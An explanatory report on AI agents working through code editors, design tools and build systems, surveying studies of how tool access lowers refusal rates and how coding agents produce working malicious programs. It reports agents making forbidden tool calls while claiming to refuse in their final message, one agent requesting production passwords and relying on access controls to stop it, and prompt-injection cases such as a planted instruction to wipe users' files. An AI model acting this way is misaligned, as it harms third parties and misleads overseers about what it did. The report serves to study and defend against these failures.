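# Generative Tools as an Attack Surface: What Changes When AI Models Work Through Code Editors, Design Tools and Build Systems

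## How editors, renderers and build systems turn model output into working artefacts

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. On its own, it changes nothing outside the conversation unless a person reads the answer and acts on it. Developers now routinely connect these models to other software, so that part of what a model writes goes straight to a program that acts on it. A model connected this way can edit an application's source code, produce a picture, fill in a spreadsheet or put a website online.

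A generative tool is software, such as a code editor, image generator or website builder, that a model can operate to make or change something. The product is called an artefact, and it can be a program, web page, image, video, chart, configuration file or office document. In one example task from *Work Agents* (2026), the product is a revised workbook and a list of the calculations and edits already done. The model's plan for this task has no effect until software applies it to the files.

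An executed artefact is one that a machine runs or renders, so that it has effects without a person first reading its source. For example, hardly anyone reads a web page's code before opening the page in a browser, which runs it. Browsers, plotting libraries and video generators are all renderers, meaning software that turns code or data into something people can see. Programs often reach users through a build system, which fetches the packages a program depends on, compiles the code, tests it and in many cases publishes the result, sometimes in a single unattended run.

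### Looking things up and making things

Many of the tools that developers give models only look things up. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which the US standards institute NIST published in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts, sorts tools by purpose. Perception tools read the environment (internet search, a company database), reasoning tools help with planning or calculation, and action tools affect the environment directly, for example by running code or operating a website. A second table sorts tools by permission. An assistant that researches a question on the open internet needs only read permission, while a coding agent, which is a model that reads and edits files and runs commands in a loop to finish a software task, needs write permission.

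Write permission makes a tool generative. A search tool can give a model false or hostile material, but it doesn't change the files and pages it searches. An editor creates or changes artefacts that other people and machines will later use.

Use has shifted towards action tools. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, catalogued 177,436 publicly available tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use, although they made up only 36% of the tools available. Software development accounted for 90% of downloads. Stein measured use by downloads, which count installations, not individual calls, and warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The direction of the trend is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

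Surveys also show that more people are using AI agents. In April 2026, 59% of the 1,100 respondents to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) used them at work, up from 31% in the programming site's 2025 survey, and daily use rose from 14% to 37%. The growth includes people who do not write code. Lovable and Replit, two services that build websites and apps from a plain-language description, each gained 22 percentage points in a year. Still, 63% of respondents rarely or never let an agent run entirely unattended. In August 2026, the head of OpenAI's coding agent Codex said it had more than 20 million weekly users, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). Internal figures that the broadcaster CNBC obtained give roughly the same total for OpenAI's coding and office agents combined, so fewer people may be using Codex to write software.

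### The loop

A model cannot open a file or run a command itself. A second program, which engineers call the harness, does that for it. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the layer of software that surrounds a model with tools, memory, permission boundaries and feedback channels. The harness passes files to the model, carries out the actions the model requests and enforces limits on them.

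In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes first-hand how this works at OpenAI. The sequence is as follows, with the permission check made explicit.

1. A user types a request. The harness adds standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note on which folder the work takes place in, and sends all of it to the model.
2. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and its arguments. A typical call names the command-line tool and gives the command that prints a certain file.
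3. The harness checks whether its permissions allow the call, asks the user if they require it, and executes the call. The workspace, meaning the set of files the agent works on, may now be different.
4. The harness appends the output to the conversation, whether that is the contents of a file, an error message or a test report, and sends the longer conversation back to the model.
5. The model returns another tool call, and the cycle repeats until it produces a message with no call in it.

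A single request can set off hundreds of calls. Bolin points out that the main output is often the code on the user's machine, while the closing message mainly signals that the agent has finished. A user who reads only that message has seen only the model's description of the artefact.

The software that turns a model's output into working code can be small. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes Ark, a coding agent built for teaching, whose central loop takes 18 lines of code. The whole program has 1,471 lines and gives the model five tools. Ark solved eight of ten maintenance tasks in a miniature online shop, with an average of 7.1 tool calls per task.

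Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Code*, put the loop into symbols. Let W be the workspace, a set of files f₁, …, fₙ. A tool γ takes arguments x, such as a file name or a command, and returns an observation o that depends on the workspace as it stands:

o = γ(x; W)

The step also produces the next workspace:

W⁺ = Φ(W, o)

Here Φ is the transition map, which represents what the tool did to the files. W⁺ equals W if the tool only reads or searches, and differs from W if the tool writes, installs or runs something. The next call starts from W⁺, so a task of K calls produces a chain of workspaces, the last of which contains the artefact.

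This notation covers only files. Saha and colleagues restricted their agents' network access, so files were most of what mattered for their purposes. But a command that uploads a page to a public server may leave every file in W unchanged, even though it is the most consequential step in the task.

### Why feedback matters

In a chat, a person who asks a model for code has to copy it out, run it and paste any errors back. The loop does this automatically. If a script contains a misspelt name, the test run prints an error with a line number, the loop sends that error to the model, and the model's next call replaces the line. Fu and colleagues identify three properties of code that make this possible: a machine can execute it, the harness can inspect what happened, and the unfinished program persists between steps, so each attempt builds on the last.

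Repeated attempts can greatly improve the chance of success. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets a small program right three times in ten and that a test exposes every failure. Five independent attempts then have a 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, chance of producing at least one working version. Real repairs are not independent. An error message often points to the faulty line, which helps, but a model working from a wrong interpretation of the task may make the same mistake five times.

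Feedback only corrects what the checks examine. Both of Ark's failures passed every test the agent could run, but hidden tests caught them. In one, the repair rejected the invalid orders in the visible tests but raised the wrong type of error when a customer record had no identification field. In the other, the agent renamed a function and updated the visible test, but missed another file that still used the old name. The loop therefore first removes visible faults, such as crashes, missing images and broken links, which would have warned a user to look more closely. It repairs harmful programs in the same way as harmless ones, because compiler errors do not depend on what a program is for.

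### What holds the loop in

Developers usually contain a coding agent with a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, network addresses and system functions a running program can reach. Ark uses a simple version. It works on a temporary copy of the project, can run only one fixed test command and requests the user's approval before applying a change. Larger systems have several levels of permission. Fu and colleagues describe a read-only tier, a tier for edits and tests inside the sandbox, and a full-access tier for network access, passwords, deployment and publishing packages. They want a person to approve each action in the full-access tier.

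How much a sandbox covers depends on the product. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox in January 2026 applied only to the built-in command-line tool, and tools that users connected through MCP had to supply their own limits. Goel (2026) notes in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* that an agent can also indirectly gain powers it lacks in its sandbox by triggering build jobs that run elsewhere, with production passwords and the right to deploy software.

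### A sales page, made twice

Take a shop that sells garden furniture and wants a web page for its end-of-summer sale, with 20% off every bench until Sunday.

In the first version, the owner uses a chatbot with no tools. The model returns a headline, sales copy and a block of page code, all as text in a chat window. The owner reads it, perhaps corrects a price, and then either pastes it into the shop's website or discards it.

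In the second version, the harness gives the model an editor, an image generator and a publishing service. The model first calls the editor, which creates the page and a short script that calculates the sale prices. It then calls the image generator with a description of a bench on a lawn, and a picture file appears in the workspace. A test run opens the page in a browser and reports that the picture is missing because the page refers to the wrong folder. The model fixes this with another edit. It then calls the publishing service, which returns a public web address, and the owner receives a message that the page is live.

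| Version | What exists at the end | Who or what acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat text | Sales copy and page code in a chat window | The owner, who reads it and decides whether to use it |
| With tools | Page code and a pricing script | Each visitor's browser, which runs the script and displays a price |
| With tools | A picture of a bench | Shoppers, who judge the product by it |
| With tools | A live page at a public address | Search engines, which index it, and customers, who order from it |
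| With tools | A closing message | The owner, who may read nothing else |

The wording could be identical in both versions. In the first, the owner has to handle everything before it reaches a customer. In the second, the owner can still inspect everything, but the page works even if they don't.

### Where the harm comes from

The same page can go wrong in three ways. The first is misuse, where the user asks for something harmful, such as a page that imitates a bank's login screen. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues found in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) that models refuse less often when tools are present.

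In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for an innocent user, and the model follows them. The owner of the furniture shop might ask the model to take product details from a supplier's website, where somebody has hidden text telling it to send customers to a different payment address. Code editors have already been targets. *AI coding tools exploded in 2025* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that an intruder planted a prompt in Amazon's coding assistant that year, directing it to wipe users' files, though Amazon said that no customer resources were affected.

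Model error doesn't require a bad actor. If the pricing script applies the 20% discount twice, the shop sells its benches at 36% off until someone notices. The category also includes unwanted behaviour that is more than a simple mistake, such as adding a deceptive feature to a page when its owner didn't ask for one.

Stein divides the field differently, counting hijacked agents as misuse, along with criminals' direct use of agents, and grouping mistakes with misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its user's intentions. Separating misuse from prompt injection is useful because they need different remedies. A model can decline to build the false bank page, but it has no reason to decline the furniture page, because the request is harmless and the danger is in something the model reads partway through the job.

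An artefact can then harm machines or beliefs. It harms machines through what it does when it runs. A program can delete files, copy passwords or open a server to intruders without anyone having to believe anything. An artefact harms beliefs through what people conclude on seeing it. A chart with a distorted axis or a video of a speech that never took place can mislead viewers while doing nothing unusual to the computer that displays it. Stein observes that agents without action tools can still deceive their users, so plain chatbots could already cause this second kind of harm. With generative tools, a false claim can now appear as a professional-looking page at a public address and reach people who never spoke to the model. The imitation bank page involves both kinds of harm, since the visitor has to believe the page is real before the browser sends the password. A sandbox around the browser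 would protect the visitor's computer from such a page, but not the password that the visitor types into it.

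## Why models refuse fewer harmful requests when they have tools

Developers usually measure a model's refusal rate, the share of harmful requests it declines, by making such requests in a chat. This works well enough for a chatbot, but it can badly mislead anyone who then connects the same model to tools, because a model that declines a request in conversation will sometimes carry it out once it has tools.

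### One request in five settings

The clearest measurement comes from Rodríguez and colleagues, who tested eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on AgentHarm, a public benchmark in which each harmful task comes with the software functions that would carry it out. They kept each request the same and varied the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), the available tools, and a closing line that asked for either a written answer or an action. The table gives refusal rates for three of the eight models.

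| Setting | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat, no tools | 94.1% | 96.8% | 93.5% |
| Agent instructions, but no tools | 96.3% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| Tools visible, written answer requested | 55.1% | 81.1% | 87.1% |
| The same, with standing advice to use tools | 39.5% | 73.0% | 85.0% |
| Direct order to call the tools | 9.6% | 29.5% | 78.0% |

All eight models refused less often under a direct order than in plain chat, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Telling a model that it was an autonomous agent made little difference on its own. Refusals began to fall when the models were shown seven general tools, for jobs such as sending email or running code, along with the function for the harmful task. Showing the tools accounted for 23% to 62% of the total fall, or 35% to 88% if the system prompt also advised the model to use them, even though the closing line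 still asked for prose. Refusal rates in chat did not reliably predict the later results, as the three models in the table are within about three points of each other in chat but end up 68 points apart.

The size of the fall is less certain than its direction, because the scoring method changes where the fall begins. In the settings without tools, another AI model judged whether each answer was a refusal. With tools present, the researchers searched the output for the harmful function call. The change in scoring can't explain the whole fall, since refusals drop again between the last two rows, where the scoring is the same. By the count used for the chat baseline, the models also refused between 23% and 61% of AgentHarm's harmless requests in plain chat, so part of the fall may be a loss of excessive caution.

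The measured drop in Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate is probably somewhat exaggerated too. On a larger set of requests, the model refused 7.5% in a single exchange but 31.6% when the researchers let each task run to its end. For the other seven models, the two rates differed by no more than about seven percentage points. Where possible, the researchers also switched off the models' reasoning modes, which many deployed agents use.

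### Recognising harm without refusing

One might expect that tool descriptions crowd out the request, so that the model no longer registers it as harmful. Rodríguez and colleagues tested this by looking inside the models. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, which researchers call activations. The team recorded the activations just before the model produced the first word of its answer. They averaged them over harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones and took the difference, scaled to length one:

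r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

The result, r, is a direction in the space of activations. The further a new request's activations lie along r, the more they resemble the model's usual activations for harmful requests, so this distance serves as a kind of harm score. The researchers scored each request with a direction they had calculated without using that request.

A direction calculated only from chat prompts still helped distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones when tools were present, so the models still contained information about harm. When one harmful and one harmless tool prompt were picked at random, the harmful one scored higher along this direction 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

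The team then compared refusals at equal harm scores. In chat, most models refused harmful requests almost regardless of the score. With tools, refusals were rare below a certain score and common above it. Among the third of requests with the lowest scores, refusal rates in the two settings differed by 43 to 98 percentage points, and the gap was smaller for the most harmful requests. In all eight models, the score at which the model refused half the time was higher with tools. This suggests that models with tools still detect harm but need more of it before they refuse.

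This explanation assumes that a harm score means the same thing in both settings, which is only partly true. Directions calculated separately for chat and tool prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.22 to 0.71, where 1 would mean they were identical. The study also can't show which stage of training produced the higher threshold.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) reached a somewhat different conclusion in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They tested five open models on 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. They calculated a direction from harmful and harmless chat prompts, much as Rodríguez and colleagues did, but treated it as the model's refusal signal. This signal weakened in four of the five models when tools were present, and in all five a weaker signal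 predicted an unsafe call.

On this account, tools weaken the signal itself. But Rodríguez and colleagues saw a similar drop in their own models and found that it was no larger than the shift along randomly chosen directions. The drop may only reflect a general change in how the model represents a prompt full of tool descriptions. Gupta and colleagues also restored the signal to its chat level, which prevented only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models. It prevented 90% in the fifth, Gemma-3-27B, but nearly always by stopping the model from calling any tool. A weakened signal therefore explains at most part of the fall in refusals, and how the signal affects the model's actions seems to matter more.

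### Refusing in the text while the call goes ahead

In the experiments above, a model refuses in one setting and complies in another. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether models do both in a single run. Its GAP benchmark gave six frontier models simulated jobs in six fields, including pharmaceuticals, law and software infrastructure. Most runs included a request for something off limits, such as the records of patients in a drug trial. A program checked every tool call against a list of forbidden actions, so the main score did not depend on an AI judge. A run counted as a gap case if the model made at least one forbidden call and then declined the request in its final message.

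Each scenario ran under three system prompts. The neutral prompt described the job. The safety prompt also told the model to verify authorisation before calling any tool, and the encouraging prompt told it to call tools first and proactively. The table shows the share of runs in which a model attempted no forbidden call.

| Model | Neutral | Safety wording | Encouraging wording |
|---|---|---|---|
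| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Changing a few sentences in the system prompt shifted GPT-5.2's score by 57 points, more than the difference between most of these models. With the safety wording, it did about as well as Claude did with the wording that encouraged tool use. Unlike the other models, DeepSeek seemed to become safer when told to use tools, mainly because it then made fewer calls of any kind, and Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why.

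Even with the safety wording, models sometimes declined in their final message after making a forbidden tool call. These gap cases made up 219 of roughly 4,500 runs, or about 5%, and occurred in all six models. With the encouraging wording, GPT-5.2 declined in its final message in 266 runs but had made a forbidden call in 211 of them. An operator who monitored only the final messages would have counted all 266 runs as refusals.

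In these cases, the refusal may not contradict the tool calls, because the benchmark scores the text written after the calls have finished. A model may have fetched the patient records and then declined to pass them on. Fetching them is still a violation if the model was forbidden to look at them, but it differs from exporting them while claiming to refuse.

Claude's lead is also open to interpretation. It made no tool call in 74% of neutral runs, and among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude mostly avoids tools and is not better at following the rules. This seems harsh, since a proper refusal also involves making no call. A better test would be whether Claude also makes no calls when the request is legitimate.

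### Attempted and completed violations

A model attempts a violation when it issues a forbidden tool call. The violation is complete once the harness has carried out the call and the call has taken effect. A developer can learn about the model from its attempts, but whether a violation is completed also depends on all the software around the model, including any permission system.

Cartagena and Teixeira separated the two by adding runtime rules to some of their runs. These rules checked each call as the agent worked, blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. Leaks, meaning runs in which a model made a forbidden call and then repeated private data in its text, became rarer in all six models. Under the neutral prompt, the reduction ranged from 6 points for Claude to 31 for GLM-4.7. Attempts at forbidden calls did not fall detectably, although the experiment could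 have missed an effect smaller than 10 to 13 points.

Cartagena and Teixeira take this to mean that enforcement catches violations without changing the model's behaviour. The claim that it catches violations is well supported. But the experiment was very unlikely to show a change in behaviour, because models learned of the rules only when a call failed, and by then the run already counted as an attempt. Announcing the rules in advance could well deter some attempts, as the effect of the safety wording suggests.

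A model can also become less careful when it relies on a safeguard. In one infrastructure run, Claude identified the request in its reasoning as an attempt to manipulate it and listed reasons not to help. It then concluded it could "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission", and requested four production passwords and keys. The access controls happened to be active in that run and blocked the requests. Without them, the tool would have returned the passwords and keys.

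Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) designed the experiment in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* around attempts and completions, but it supports less than the title suggests. They simulated a bank that limited transfers to $1,000 each and banned splitting larger sums. Two older open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, handled 1,500 runs between them, some with a transfer tool and some in chat alone. When the prompt described the transfer ambiguously, for instance as an internal adjustment, Llama broke the rules in 85% of runs with tools and Mistral in 76%. When the request was plain, the figures were 63% and zero.

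Yu and colleagues contrast these rates with a rate of zero in chat, but that rate is zero by design, because a model without a transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer. The only fair comparison is with the advice the models gave in text. On that measure, the abstract's claim that both models "maintain perfect compliance in text-only settings" is true of Llama, but the paper's own results contradict it for Mistral. Mistral gave advice that broke the policy in 2% of chats where the user claimed special authority, and in 18% of those that required arithmetic or described an emergency. With tools, it broke the policy in emergency runs at the same rate, 18%.

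The paper's figures on completion have a similar problem. On the arithmetic tasks, Llama attempted a violation in 82% of runs and completed one in 41%, and Yu and colleagues credit the difference to external enforcement. But the first figure comes from a version of the bank that blocked forbidden transfers, and the second from a version that had nothing to stop them. A simpler explanation is that only half of the runs used the permissive bank. If Llama attempted a violation in 82 of 100 runs, about 41 would then go through, and the difference would not measure how well guardrails work.

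Attempts can also fail because the model is not good enough at the task, though this offers less protection with each generation of models. When Rodríguez and colleagues let tasks run to completion, Llama-3.1-8B met every criterion for the harmful task in only 6% of the runs in which it called the harmful function, compared with 53% for Qwen3-8B and 59% for Gemma-4-31B.

### From bank transfers to editors and design tools

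Most of the tools in these benchmarks look up records, send messages or move money. But the general tools that Rodríguez and colleagues showed their models include one that runs code, and GAP's infrastructure jobs involve configuration files and passwords, which build systems also handle. On those jobs, the six models avoided forbidden calls in an average of 21% of neutral runs, compared with 56% on human resources jobs. This gives no reason to think software work is safer, but reading a password is different from writing a harmful program.

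The gap could be smaller or larger in an editor than in Yu's bank. In the bank, the harm is visible in the call itself, as an amount above $1,000. An editor's call writes a file, and the harm is in the contents, which the model has to compose word by word, much as it would in a chat. Refusal training might therefore carry over better to an editor than to a transfer tool. But an editing job can take hundreds of calls, most of them about error messages and failing tests, which can obscure the purpose of the whole job.

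There is some evidence for both effects. *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (2026) found that models in code editors mostly kept refusing when a harmful request came as a single edit, but not when the same content was part of a full engineering workflow. Other coding agents have refused at first and then complied partway through the job. A developer who tested only single edits would have missed these failures.

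*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason why length might matter and is also the closest test to visual work. The researchers gave 11 models harmful requests paired with pictures, first without tools and then with four tools, for zooming, labeling objects, reading text in images and running code on the picture. With tools, the share of harmful requests that a model failed to refuse rose for all 11, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. It rose least for GPT-5.4, from 14.6% to 16.8%, and most for GLM-5V-Turbo, from 38.7% to 51.3%. For Claude Opus 4.7, it rose from 20.8% to 25.5%. These increases are much smaller than most of those Rodríguez and colleagues measured under a direct order, perhaps because the models here could choose not to use the tools.

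Takehi and colleagues suggest that tool results accumulate in the conversation and make the original request less prominent, which they call context dilution. Models failed more often after calling more tools, but this is weak evidence by itself, since a model that is about to refuse has little need to call one. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. When the researchers repeated the original request and picture just before the final answer, failures fell by 7.6% on average, and every model improved. The content of the tool results seems to matter little, since a fake zoom tool that returned the unchanged picture produced almost the same failure rate as a real one.

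Context dilution cannot explain the drop in refusals that Rodríguez and colleagues found when tools were merely visible, because no tool results had yet come back. But both causes could reduce refusals in an editor. The model could start with a higher threshold for refusal, and the request could then have less influence as tool results fill the context. Repeating the request would address only the dilution.

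The tools in that experiment mostly examined pictures, and the harmful output was usually text. With design tools, the picture itself can be the harmful output. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 image generators with 669 requests for pictures that would help someone do harm, such as instructional diagrams, deceptive interfaces and false records. The generators rarely refused, so developers who connect a language model to an image generator can't rely on the generator to refuse such requests. Image generators may decline nudity or gore and still produce a convincing forged document, because nothing in it looks violent or obscene. The study didn't include a chat version of the same requests, so it can't show that the tool lowered refusal.

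### Refusal rates of commercial coding agents

Developers have begun to publish refusal rates for models working inside coding tools. These rates appear in system cards, the documents in which a company describes a new model and its safety tests, such as Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The web digest *Claude Code*, named after Anthropic's coding agent, gives the results of a test in that agent's harness. Mythos Preview refused 96.72% of malicious tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.94%, although the two ran with different settings for a reminder in the file tool.

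These refusal rates are far higher than most of the open-weight models' rates under a direct order, so models can clearly refuse well when they have tools. They do not show that the gap between chat and tool use has closed, because all the tasks ran inside the harness and did not measure how often the same models would have refused in chat.

The improvement may also make models less helpful with legitimate requests. Mythos Preview succeeded on 92.75% of the harmless and dual-use tasks (those with both legitimate and harmful uses), compared with 97.47% for Sonnet 4.6. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a similar trade-off for Sonnet 5, which refused malicious requests in Claude Code's cybersecurity tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Security staff write and run some of the same code as intruders, so a model that refuses requests based on the code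 alone will refuse some legitimate ones.

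## Coding agents that write malicious programs

A refusal rate groups together all the responses in which a model did not decline. That is a tolerable shortcut for written advice, but a program also has to work. A coding agent that agrees to write spyware (software that secretly records what a person does on a device) might produce a harmless teaching example, a file with syntax errors, a program that crashes on startup, or working spyware.

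Coding agents that refuse risky requests about equally often can still do very different amounts of harm. Ge, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines*, asked agents to carry out risky operations, such as deleting files or running untrusted code, then inspected the sandbox to see what had changed. When given the risky code and asked directly, Claude Code with the Sonnet 4.5 model refused 28% of requests, and OpenCodeInterpreter, an open-source agent, refused 32% with a small CodeLlama model. Yet Claude Code completed 70% of the operations and OpenCodeInterpreter only 6%, because it usually went ahead but didn't achieve the intended effect.

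Refusal rates from different studies are also hard to compare. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed 13 public collections of requests for malicious code. The collections range from 100 to 12,662 requests and classify malware differently, and none came with a standard statistic for how well raters agreed on what counts as a refusal. Some also mix requests for working programs with requests for information, such as how a type of malware spreads. In Young and Moody's unpublished benchmark, 13 coding models refused nearly all requests for information but complied more often when the matching request was for code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points, so a collection with more requests for information and fewer for code could make the same model look much safer.

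### Four checks on one program

JAWS-Bench, a benchmark Saha and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures more than whether an agent refuses each request. It applies four checks to the agent's work.

1. Did the agent comply? An AI judge (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) reads the request and the files that the agent produced.
2. Is the result harmful? The same judge decides whether the files would do what the request asked for, since an agent can comply with a harmless demonstration.
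3. Does the code parse? Standard programming tools check that it follows the grammar of its language.
4. Does it run? A second agent, which has no permission to edit the files, works out how to start the program and runs it in an isolated container. The program passes if it finishes without errors and returns exit code 0, the usual signal for success.

Only work that passes one check goes on to the next, and every score is a share of all requests. If S is the set of requests, and C, H, P and R are the cases that comply, are harmful, parse and run, the strictest score is

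|C ∩ H ∩ P ∩ R| / |S|

The researchers compared the AI judge's verdicts with their own on 100 results and disagreed with it on three. They also checked 50 of the verdicts on whether a program ran and found no mistakes.

When seven models started from an empty workspace, they complied with 61% of requests on average. The result was harmful in 58% of cases, harmful and free of syntax errors in 52%, and a running program in 27%. The share of compliant cases that ended in a running program is therefore

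58/61 × 52/58 × 27/52 = 27/61 ≈ 44%

When agents agreed to help, they wrote something harmful about 95% of the time. About 90% of that output was valid code, and about 52% of the valid code ran. Multiplied together, the unrounded fractions give 45%.

Checking whether the resulting programs run can change how safe one model looks compared with another. Llama-3.1-70B complied with 74% of requests and GPT-4.1 with 33%, but the shares of requests that ended in a running program were much closer, at 23% for Llama and 19% for GPT-4.1. Much of the difference in compliance came from attempts that didn't produce a running program.

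### Finishing someone else's malware

The 182 requests for the empty workspace came with no code. Saha and colleagues also tested agents on 100 single malicious files, each with a gap to fill, and on 180 malicious multi-file projects, each missing the body of one function.

| Share of all requests | Empty workspace | One file | Many files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent complied | 61% | 78% | 84% |
| Result was also harmful | 58% | 71% | 74% |
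| Code also parsed | 52% | 26% | 60% |
| Program also ran | 27% | 4% | 31% |

The averages for the empty workspace include a seventh model, Llama-3-8B, which is missing from the other two columns. Together, the six models that appear in all three columns complied with 56% of requests in the empty workspace and produced a running program for 28%, or half of the requests they complied with.

Agents complied with malicious requests much more often when the workspace already contained code. GPT-4.1 complied with 33% of requests in an empty workspace, 98% with one file and 97% with many. Saha and colleagues suggest that a gap in existing code makes the request look like ordinary code completion. The many-file projects also supplied working imports and starting points, which probably helped the finished programs run.

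The 4% in the one-file column mostly reflects the agent's mistakes rather than caution. In about half of those runs, the agent failed at least once to replace the marker showing where the missing code belonged, and in about 11% it never replaced it. Other runs produced files with missing imports or no way to start. The judge is instructed to class a file that still contains the marker as a refusal, so some of these mistakes count as good behaviour.

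The high harm scores also call for some caution. When the workspace already contains one or many files, the judge is told to count any completed gap as harmful, even if the new code is innocent by itself, because the whole program is malicious. The attacker also needs much less help in these cases because almost all of the program is already written. An uncensored language model wrote the many-file projects for the researchers, so an attacker able to make such projects might ask the same model for the missing function. The empty workspace therefore gives a better idea of what an agent adds for someone with no programming skill. The workspaces with existing files are more useful for testing whether an agent notices what kind of project it is working on.

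### What the agent adds

Saha and colleagues also compared agents with the same models working alone, using only requests that named the attack they wanted. The attack success rate, meaning the share of requests that led to a harmful result, was on average 1.6 times as high with an agent. This figure is the average of seven ratios, so a small rise from a low starting rate can raise it considerably. Qwen3-235B's rate, for example, rose 2.3-fold, from 11% to 26%. The average success rate itself rose from 31% to 45%, or about 1.4-fold.

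GPT-4.1 was an exception to the rise. Its attack success fell from 34% to 15%, largely because it asked for clarification in runs where nobody was there to answer.

Part of the increase from chat to tool use may come from the harness rather than the tools. In the example Saha and colleagues trace, the model first refused. The harness then sent an automatic instruction to continue without human help, and the model made a new plan, described the task as educational and began writing the program. A harness that stopped after a clear refusal would have prevented this, but it would also stop some legitimate jobs that the model refused because it misunderstood them.

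The researchers also changed the standing instructions, telling agents to check both the request and the existing files for possible harm before starting work. On the many-file projects, compliance with harmful requests fell by roughly 19 to 43 percentage points in four of the five models, but hardly changed in the fifth, Qwen3-235B. The experiment tested only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how the instruction affects ordinary work.

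### Running without errors and working as an attack

The models in JAWS-Bench date from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents that agree to write a malicious program are probably more likely to produce one that works. Ge and colleagues' test offers some evidence of this. When they described a risky operation in words, so that the agent had to write its own code, Claude Code refused 34% of direct requests and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.1, refused 14%. For both products, about 93% of the attempts that the agent did not refuse had the intended effect. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 44% in JAWS-Bench, because deleting a file takes less code than a complete piece of malware. But it suggests that agents no longer make enough mistakes on small jobs to offer much protection.

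A clean exit also doesn't prove that an attack would succeed. A program written to steal passwords can finish without an error and without finding any. The test may miss working malware too, because spyware that runs continuously in the background doesn't normally finish and return exit code 0.

ExploitBench, a 2026 benchmark, uses a stricter standard. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, along with the patches that fix them. The model then has to build an exploit, code that uses a flaw to gain control. The benchmark divides the work into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. Anthropic's *exploit evals* explains that an automatic check confirms the lower steps by comparing the result with a patched version of V8. For the higher steps, the exploit has to work repeatedly while the arrangement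 of memory changes, so a lucky or memorised answer fails.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model completed an average of 10.75 of the 16 steps when the harness encouraged it to keep trying. Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 4.44. Without that encouragement, Mythos 5 still reached the final step on more than half of the flaws. Anthropic ran these tests with safeguards off, so the scores measure how well a model can attack, not how often it would agree to. JAWS-Bench measures willingness directly, but its check on whether the attack works is weak.

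### Dual use

A port scanner is a program that lists which services on a network accept connections. Security testers run port scanners with the owner's permission to find weak points before criminals do, while criminals run them to choose a way in. In dual-use cases like this, the code can be identical, so a reader can't tell from the code alone whether the owner gave permission.

Other cases depend on consent. An employer may openly install monitoring software on a company laptop, while an abusive partner may secretly install very similar software on somebody's phone. Anthropic lists monitoring without consent among the uses its models should refuse, but a coding agent usually has only the user's word about whether the person being monitored has agreed.

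For this reason, Anthropic reports two scores for its models in Claude Code. One is the refusal rate on 61 malicious requests, such as those for malware or programs that flood a server with traffic. The other is the success rate on 61 legitimate requests, many of them for sensitive work such as testing a website for weaknesses. Anthropic runs each request ten times. These are the results from June 2026.

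| Model | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% |
| Opus 4.8 | 95.24% | 94.84% |
| Mythos Preview | 95.41% | 91.12% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 76.60% | 97.33% |

Mythos 5 refuses a smaller share of malicious requests than Mythos Preview but completes more of the legitimate ones, the same trade-off as in Anthropic's earlier results. Better judgement can still improve one score without lowering the other. Mythos 5 beats Sonnet 4.6 on both scores, and Opus 4.8 completes more legitimate work than Mythos Preview while refusing malicious requests at almost the same rate.

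The test has only 61 malicious requests, so the five-point difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 amounts to about three requests. Scores from different system cards are also not directly comparable. Sonnet 4.6 refused about 81% in April, but Anthropic has since changed the AI model that grades the answers. The first column measures only how often the models refused. Mythos 5 failed to refuse in nearly 10% of malicious runs, but the table doesn't show how many of those runs produced a working program.

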